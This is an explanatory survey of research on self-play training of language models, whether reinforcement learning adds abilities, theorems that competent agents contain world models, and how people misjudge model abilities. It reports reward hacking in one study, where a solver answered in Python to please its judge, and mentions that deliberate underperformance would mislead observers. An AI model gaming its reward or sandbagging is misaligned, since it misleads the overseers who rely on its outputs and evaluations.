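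One language model plays two roles, proposer and solver. Every exercise involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to find the true output. Zhao and colleagues discarded any program that crashed, called certain risky software packages, or gave different outputs when run twice. They started the process with one program, which returns its input unchanged.

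The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts at an exercise that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward if the solver fails all 8 of its attempts, since the exercise may be impossible, or if it succeeds on all 8, since there is nothing left to learn. If the solver succeeds on 2 of 8, the proposer gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The formula gives the highest reward for the hardest exercises that the solver gets right at least once. The proposer gets 0.875 for one success in eight but only 0.5 for four, although Zhao and colleagues write that exercises of moderate difficulty get the highest reward.

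The best-known result is for a 7-billion-weight model that already specialised in code. Its average over coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the two models started from different versions of the same model. The rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the ordinary version, while Zhao and colleagues used one specialised in code. When they also started from the ordinary version, their scores averaged about 46.8, against the rival's 48.6. Several models trained on human-collected maths problems also remained ahead in maths.

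More basically, the starting model matters because its developers had pretrained it on an enormous amount of human text and code. "Zero data" describes only the later stage of training. Before it wrote its first exercise, the model could already program, follow instructions in English and do some maths. Stronger starting models also gained more. A code model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A Llama model that was much weaker at programming and maths gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from standard training on problems collected by humans.

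### When the verifier is another model

Most requests people make to a chatbot have no answer that Python can check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead judges replies with a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict which replies people would prefer.

Kuba and colleagues also gave two roles to a single model, a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. As the challenger, it writes a request, and as the solver, it answers that request several times. A judge scores the answers, and the solver's training favours those that score above average. The challenger's reward is the negative of the average score, so its training favours requests that the solver handles badly.

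They then compared the trained model with the original on a standard collection of requests, with GPT-4o judging which reply was better or whether they tied. A model compared with itself wins, loses and ties equally often, so the baseline win rate was one third. The trained model won 40.6% of the time, almost the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on human-written requests. Adding self-play after training on the human-written requests raised the win rate to 43.1%, but worsened performance on one set of typical chatbot questions.

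With an earlier judge, the solver had started answering most requests in Python, even when the request didn't call for code. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. Kuba and colleagues reduced the problem by having the original model grade each exchange on a seven-point checklist, which included whether the reply was clear and answered the request.

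The checklist doesn't test whether a reply is true. After about a thousand rounds of training, the challenger generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The solver's reply gave the pressure at that depth as about a thousand times the pressure at sea level, when it is really about eleven times. Nothing in the training loop checks such claims against the physical world, and a judge that misses the mistake will reward a fluent wrong answer as if it were right. Kuba and colleagues accept that, when a program can't verify the answers, the judge's own judgement and human knowledge of the physical world both limit how good the model can become.

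Language Self-Play removes human-set tasks only from its last stage. The starting model was trained on human text, human preferences shaped the judge, and people chose the goal of scoring well with that judge.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the learned judge by having the proposer do each task first. One test used AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. The proposer explores the apps, makes some changes, describes the result as a task and saves the final state. The solver receives only the description, and the verifier checks whether the solver reaches the same state.

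A model with 30 billion weights trained this way completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks, close to the 62.65% achieved with reinforcement learning on tasks that AppWorld's creators had spent five months writing. But people also built the apps, and the proposer can only invent tasks that those apps support.

*Explorer-Zero* also addresses a weakness in common forms of reinforcement learning, which compare several attempts at the same task and favour the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all earn a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. A solver that succeeds 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row in 66% of cases ($0.95^8$). Liu and colleagues therefore also save intermediate states, so that a failed attempt earns some reward for partial progress. Their proposer reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time.

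### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If these systems all start from pretrained models, self-play may only be drawing out abilities that the models already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for reinforcement learning with checkable answers in general. (Zhao worked on this study as well as on *Absolute Zero*.) They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

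$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a test, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training then raises that chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful, but it solves fewer distinct problems.

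Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many models. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base versions caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart after 128 attempts. The base models also already had a fair chance of producing the trained models' solutions.

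A model that gets hundreds of attempts at a maths question could guess the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school maths questions. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. Results on coding problems were similar, and it's almost impossible to pass a full set of program tests by guessing.

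Some of the newest work supports this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but cut its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a proof that such a trade-off is unavoidable, with one exception. (The proof is unrelated to the "no free lunch" theorem that Goldfeder and colleagues cite.) The proof assumes that the base model chooses from a fixed set of strategies shared across problems, and that training multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, boosting some strategies makes others less likely, including some that had the best chance of solving other problems. Since the proof assumes that training only re-weights existing strategies, it can't show whether real training ever does anything else.

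Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which parts of a model's answers account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. The training had raised a small model's score on competition maths problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers, but wherever it and the trained model disagreed about the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), they inserted the trained model's choice. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised the score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

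This is strong evidence that the base model could already produce most of the answer. But it would not have made the few borrowed choices by itself. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. A sampling method that makes the base model's likely outputs even more likely gave no consistent gain on these problems either. In this case, training added a small number of good decisions, and the rest of the answer followed from them.

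Other studies question whether the curves cross as generally as Yue and colleagues suggest. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that a limit on answer length can create or hide a crossover, because it cuts off more of one model's answers than the other's. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights still showed small crossovers, while two with 7 billion weights showed no reliable loss.

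There is also evidence that richer training can add capabilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that when models used tools over several rounds, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the reverse of the result for maths. This may be because retrying from scratch is a poor substitute for learning to chain several steps together.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, then continued reinforcement learning. Their result shows that a few well-chosen examples can help a lot, but not that a model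 can make the same gains without a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger teacher adds abilities.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training a small model without a teacher. The model initially produced the target behaviour about 0.5% of the time, and rewarding only full success did not improve the rate. Frequent rewards for partial progress raised it to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the view that training only selects among existing abilities. But if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 256 attempts will succeed 72% of the time, so by the pass@k standard the base model could already produce the behaviour.

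The interpretation of that result depends on how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning never makes anything possible that was impossible before. AlphaZero's untrained network also gave every legal move some chance and could, with astronomical luck, have played any of its later wins, but nobody would say that it knew how to play chess when its weights were random. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce any proof, but they reply that the base models they tested needed only hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is a realistic number.

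*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the limitation varies with the base model, the task and the length of training. That seems right. Short training on maths problems with pass-or-fail rewards mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The evidence for new abilities is stronger when a model acts in an environment over many steps or trains for much longer, but fewer studies cover these cases and some of their results conflict. The change in reliability matters to an observer whether or not training adds new abilities, because a model that finds a working attack on a bank's software once in 256 attempts poses a different risk from one that finds it every time.

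### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start with two networks whose weights are random, so no pretrained model contributes to what the system learns. One network, the generator, writes short programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. The other, the learner, tries to predict the programs' output one byte at a time, as a language model predicts text. The programming language has only 18 instructions, and any string of them runs.

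The generator needs a reward that leads it towards useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but random noise is as hard to predict as anything can be and teaches nothing. They settled on a measure of whether a program's output builds on what the learner has recently managed to learn:

$$r = \left|\left\langle g,\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}})\right\rangle\right|$$

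Here $g$ is the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the learner's error on this output. $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's current weights, $\theta_{\text{half}}$ is its weights from halfway through training so far, and $P$ rescales each weight's contribution. The reward is high if learning from the output would change the weights along the line in which they have been moving. It is low for output the learner has mastered, which would hardly change the weights, and for noise, which would change them in unrelated directions.

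The generator soon found programs that print recognisable mathematics. By round 512, it had found one for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Cowsik and colleagues found none in 164 million programs drawn at random.

They then tested the learner on natural data that it had never seen, including web text, photographs, speech, music and human DNA. Its loss (the average error of its predictions) fell steadily as the amount of computation $C$ grew, following the curve

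$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the computation leaves $10^{-0.123}$, or 75%, of the gap between the current loss and the floor $E$. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, so the loss approached its floor at least as quickly as in ordinary pretraining. The floor is higher, though, because a model cannot learn from self-play what a particular web page contains. Cowsik and colleagues used text and DNA to choose the training settings, so the results for those two sources are less independent than the others.

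The learner also gained a modest ability to learn from examples. After seeing several strings with their reversals, it reversed new strings almost perfectly, and after about eight worked sums it had learned to add. A learner trained on random programs could do very little of this.

This work is far from producing a useful general system. The networks have fewer than 25 million weights, a tiny fraction of a large language model's. The learner can continue sequences of bytes but cannot answer a question in English. A hand-designed set of artificial grammars prepared a model for text and code better than self-play did. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure found in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about one particular world, such as the capital of France. Self-play can supply only the structure, however long it runs.

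The paper presents the work as an experiment on where structure comes from and suggests that self-play could complement ordinary pretraining. In a small test, a network that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes of natural sound recordings to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights.

### The human input that remains

| System | Examples | Tasks | Verifier | Goal |
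|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | People chose the game; self-play produced the positions | Rules that people supplied | Win the game |
| Absolute Zero | Human text and code in pretraining | People chose three types of exercise; the model wrote the exercises | Python | Solve exercises, and write hard but solvable ones |
| Language Self-Play | Human text in pretraining, plus instruction training | The model wrote the requests, following a human-written prompt | A judge trained to predict people's preferences | Score well with the judge |
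| Explorer-Zero | Human text in pretraining | The model invented tasks in apps and simulated worlds that people built | Comparison with a saved state | Reach that state |
| Zero-data pretraining | None for updating weights; some natural data for choosing settings | The generator wrote the programs | The programs' own output | Predict the next byte |

People set the goal in every row, and they would in other designs too, because training needs an error or a reward and somebody has to write the formula for it. Even a system that picks its own exercises does so by a rule its developers chose. The trained system may still not pursue what the developers had in mind, as the solver's habit of replying in Python shows.

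### What a list of the training data leaves out

Checking a system's training data may not show whether the system could have a certain piece of knowledge. AlphaZero trained on no human games, yet it plays better than any person, and researchers later extracted chess concepts from its network that were new to grandmasters.

Cowsik and colleagues use AlphaZero to show how this is possible. By the complexity measure in Legg and Hutter's formula, the trained network is no more complex than the short program that produced it. But the network is much larger because its weights store the results of that program's extensive computation. The rules of chess determine in principle which moves are best, but nobody can identify those moves just by reading the rules.

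A list of a system's sources therefore still helps an observer judge which facts it may know. If a system has had no contact with France, through text or otherwise, it won't know the capital. The list is much less useful for judging what a system may have worked out and checked for itself, such as a chess strategy, a proof or a flaw in a piece of software. For that, an observer also needs to know which verifiers and environments the system had, and how much computation it used. The verifier can also be a source of human knowledge. In Language Self-Play, the last stage of training uses no human-written requests, but the system still learns what people prefer from the judge.

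Developers can keep a record of everything a system generates for itself. AlphaZero's chess training would produce a record of tens of millions of games, and a person who read them all would still have to work out what the network had learned. An observer investigating what a system knows can also start from what it does well, because some theorems show that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must contain a world model, which is information that predicts the effects of its actions.

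## What broad competence implies about knowledge

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must contain a world model, however its developers trained it. Their result limits an idea from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal picture of its surroundings.

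*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean a set of estimated probabilities.

### States, actions and goals

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and an agent with at least two actions to choose from. After action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. Here, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

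The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A larger goal can link several of these into a chain with a fixed order, and it can offer a choice of chains. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain.

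Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. Here it takes the form of a failure rate $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of acting. If the best possible plan achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ achieves it at least 60% of the time.

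The theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. If $n$ is greater than 1, the choices of such an agent determine an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimates therefore improve as the agent fails less often or handles longer chains.

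### Recovering one probability

The proof is a procedure that an observer could follow. Suppose a warehouse has a door that sticks, and a robot that pushes it gets through 70% of the time. The door shuts again afterwards, and the robot can always return to it. The observer doesn't know this success rate and wants to work it out from the robot's choices.

The observer sets a goal with two alternatives. The robot can turn left and then get through the door at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or it can turn right and then get through more than $k$ times. The robot has no influence over how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the more likely alternative. Its first turn shows which one it picked, so the observer doesn't need to watch the pushes.

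The number of successes $X$ follows the binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{10}{r}\, 0.7^{\,r}\; 0.3^{\,10-r}$$

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

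The observer starts at $k = 0$ and raises $k$ until the robot first turns left. A perfect robot does so at $k = 7$, so the estimate is $7/10$, or 70%. This is exactly right here, but with ten pushes the estimate is always a multiple of 10%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

Each push adds two links to the chain, one for pushing the door and one for the outcome. Including the first turn, the depth is 21, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 14.5 percentage points for a perfect robot.

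A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose the worse alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one. In the table, this is possible when $k$ is 6 or 7, but not when it is 5 or 8. The robot's first left turn therefore comes when $k$ is 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 60%, 70% or 80%. The guarantee for this robot is 20.5 points.

Written out in full, the ten-push goal lists all 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that much simpler goals are enough. The robot chooses between getting through several times in a row and failing several times in a row. A perfect robot prefers three successes (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four successes (24%). If $p$ is the chance of getting through, the two choices show that

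$$p^3 \ge 1-p \quad\text{and}\quad p^4 \le 1-p$$

which puts $p$ between about 68% and 72%.

### How much the agent must know

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. For a transition with a 50% chance, a perfect agent must handle goals of depth 201 to guarantee that its model's error is at most 5 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must handle goals of depth 2,001 for the same guarantee.

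This procedure can estimate the probability of rare events poorly, and an observer using it could miss a rare accident altogether. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 201 allows an error about three times the probability itself. With 100 attempts, a perfect agent would bet on the event never happening, just as it would if the event were impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. This shows that the procedure can work outside the cases the proof covers.

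But these agents already had explicit world models, which they used to choose their actions. The procedure had access only to those choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's world model from outside. It gives no evidence that agents designed without a world model will develop one, so that claim rests on the proof.

One might object that the proof assumes most of what it sets out to show. The door goals are bets, and an agent that always bets well on the door must have information about how often it opens. Cifuentes points out that an agent can do as well as possible on such goals by moving at random after its first action, since it only needs to judge which outcome is more likely.

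The maintenance robot example partly answers this objection. Choosing whether to repair the machine or fetch an engineer is an ordinary decision, and deciding well requires comparing the chances of success. Everyday tasks include many such decisions, but they rarely involve comparisons fine enough to determine each probability exactly. A good record at ordinary errands is therefore stronger evidence that an agent has a rough model of common events than that it has a precise and complete one.

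Richens and colleagues also say their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. The warehouse robot has the 70% figure in a form it can act on, so in the working sense it knows how often the door opens, but it may be unable to answer a question about the door.

If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own inaccurate model, the procedure also recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. For a robot that consistently chose as though the door opened 40% of the time, the procedure would give a figure near 40%.

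### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no guarantee when $n = 1$. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a separate result for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

Suppose the robot has one attempt at the door and can push or pull. It should push if pushing works 70% of the time and pulling works 20% of the time, and also if the chances are 7% and 2%. The choice shows that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but either probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Longer chains are more informative because the robot has to compare combinations of events, so the size of each probability affects its choice.

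A narrow system that makes one judgement at a time, such as a program that labels a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", can be right every time by picking the likelier label. An observer can't tell from the labels alone how likely a tumour was, or what would happen to the patient after treatment.

A chess engine is narrow even though it plans many moves ahead, because it pursues only one goal. The first theorem doesn't cover the engine because nobody can ask it to reach a stalemate or to lose exactly three pawns. Stockfish has a perfect model of how moves change the board, but only because its programmers supplied the rules. A delivery robot that always fetches parcels from one shelf could follow a fixed route and carry no information about the rest of the warehouse.

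"General" also has a limited meaning in the theorem. It means able to achieve many goals in a single environment, which can have as few as two states. A robot that could achieve any goal in its warehouse would qualify, even if it could not translate a sentence or play cards.

### Staying competent when conditions change

An earlier theorem covers agents whose environment changes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a system that answers weather questions using a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system learns of the fault and remains as accurate as possible, it will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other instruments and how windy it usually is.

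Past reports show only that the wind and the gauge's reading are correlated. To adapt correctly, the system also needs to know that the wind causes the reading, and that jamming the gauge does not stop the wind.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general version of this. They defined regret as the loss in expected utility $U$ (the score for a decision) compared with the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

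$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

If an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of changes, its decisions determine the causal structure of every part of the environment that affects its score, along with all the probabilities. If the regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to adapt well to these changes.

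The proof resembles the door procedure. Richens and Everitt choose at random between two changes to the environment, vary how likely each one is, and find the point where the agent's best decision switches. From these switching points, they can work out the probabilities and the direction of each causal link.

The theorem applies when the agent knows what has changed and when its decision does not affect the environment. It covers forecasting the weather and classifying scans, but not moving around a warehouse. It also excludes a few finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the score's uncertainty but not its average.

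Adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, as Richens and colleagues showed by combining the two theorems. Suppose two warning lights always change together because the first controls the second. A robot that knows they change together can achieve any goal involving the lights. It needs to know which light controls the other only if someone might disconnect one.

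### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

The easiest condition to meet is that the observer can set goals, because a language model accepts almost any goal stated in words. An observer could describe both alternatives and see which one the model picks. The choice is informative only if the model is pursuing the goal in the request. If the model deliberately performed below its ability, as Stockfish does on a low skill setting, the observer's estimates would be misleading.

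Language models also usually pick their words partly at random. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if $\delta$ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between left and right will achieve at least half the success rate of the better choice, without knowing anything about the door.

An agent can almost never observe its environment fully. One that books train tickets, for example, sees web pages but not the railway's database. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds when the agent cannot see the real state of the environment, provided its goals are about that state. To be near-optimal at actually reserving seats, the booking agent must have information about how likely each action is to reserve one.

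The result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes. If the goal is to reach a page with the word "confirmed" on it, an agent could succeed every time and carry no information about whether a seat exists. Developers who reward an agent for reaching the right page are training this second kind of competence, which implies much less about what the agent knows.

Real environments also violate the simpler assumptions. Websites change, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot try again. In its present form, the procedure would also need to test every transition separately, and real environments have far too many states for that. A text file of 100 characters has more possible contents than there are atoms in the observable universe.

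Near-optimal behaviour is the hardest condition to check. If the agent always fails at even one achievable goal, $\delta$ equals 1 and the bound gives no information. Measuring $\delta$ also requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do. Richens and colleagues could calculate this for their 20-state environment because they had created it. An observer who could calculate it for the internet would already have the world model that the procedure is meant to recover.

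The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about what a particular language-model agent knows, but it gives good reason to expect that an agent that succeeds at long and varied tasks has a fairly accurate model of what commonly happens in them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem for the stronger claim that general-purpose agents need world models. But it also calls world modelling a missing piece in research on language-model agents, and it describes training a model specifically to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions.

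### Predicting orbits without gravity

A system can also predict very accurately without having the model an observer would expect. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law.

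They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. The transformer had 109 million weights, and its predictions on solar systems it had not seen had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Under Newton's laws, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how they move. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct answer was a simple function of these quantities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for new orbits. If the network had organised what it learned around Newton's quantities, it should have given similar answers for physically similar situations. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different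 situations and different answers for very similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. It found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

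A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the orbit, and it needed the mass to calculate the force. To make the force test fair, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where each noticeably affects the other's motion. The best-fitting formula was still wrong, with a force proportional to $m_1/e^{r}$.

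Such a system may instead keep enough information to make its predictions and lose some of the rest. In networks trained on the board game Othello, the most likely next move was legal about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

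### Why the orbits do not refute the theorems

The orbit network had no actions or goals, so neither theorem applies to it. The two groups also mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues mean information that predicts the next state, and the orbit network predicted the next positions extremely well. Vafa and colleagues were looking for a compact set of quantities that the network would reuse on new problems. A large collection of separate rules could meet the first definition but not the second.

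The theorems would lead us to expect the network's failure if training only required it to continue undisturbed orbits, since that doesn't take Newton's law. The law would matter for an agent that had to steer spacecraft through many solar systems, or predict what would happen if a sun suddenly became heavier.

Vafa and colleagues also studied what a network learns from a little further training, which measures the information it already carries only indirectly. A network could have information about the masses in its internal activity but not use it when learning to predict forces. The results are strong evidence that the network had not organised its predictions around Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it lacked the relevant information.

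Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity in 2023, using a network designed around his laws of motion. The ordinary transformer's failure therefore does not show that neural networks cannot learn gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the transformer failed, a question the original experiment left open.

The $R^2$ of 0.9999 is the most worrying detail for an observer, because it was a fair measure of how well the network predicted new orbits but did not indicate how badly the same network would do with forces.

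## Inferring abilities from performance

People often infer abilities from performance. An applicant who explains a contract clearly in an interview can probably draft one too, because the two skills tend to go together in people. The orbit network shows that this inference can fail badly for a machine, but users and evaluators still have to judge what a system can do from a sample of what it has done.

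### What people expect after one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this inference about language models. They call the rule people follow the "human generalization function", written $b(x \mid x', f)$. For a person who has seen model $f$ answer question $x'$, it gives their belief, from 0 to 1, that $f$ will answer another question $x$ correctly.

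These beliefs matter because people give a model the tasks they expect it to do well. Its performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

where $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $h$ is the share of the model's work that consists of question $x$. A benchmark uses the same mix of questions for every model. In real use, people choose the mix, and they may choose differently for different models.

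A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still give its users more wrong answers, because users infer what a model can do from what they have seen it do. Suppose two models can both answer every arithmetic question. The first can do nothing else, and its users soon notice this, ask it only arithmetic questions, and always get right answers. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Users who see it solve a multivariable problem assume that it can solve single-variable ones too. If they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

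To measure real beliefs, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it.

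A small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds, so people generalise in consistent ways. According to its predictions, a wrong answer changes beliefs more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%). These habits work for judging other humans, but they misled people about Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta. It correctly tracked who was playing where in a puzzle about a soccer team, which raised people's expectations for an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

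The researchers also scored how well the predicted beliefs matched the actual results of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392.

This reversal is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The scores are very close, they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and they use predicted beliefs in place of real ones. The size of the scores is more informative. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so scores of about 0.38 mean that people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong.

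### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People might do better if they could read the answer they are judging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested this with 301 people and three models. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally can't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

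They measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the extra error in people's confidence compared with the model's. To calculate the error, they sorted the answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

If people are 90% sure of a group of answers but only 60% of those answers are right, that group has an error of 30 percentage points. The total error is an average over all $N$ answers.

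The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, someone who is guessing will be more confident in the right one 50% of the time, and a perfect judge 100% of the time.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
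| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

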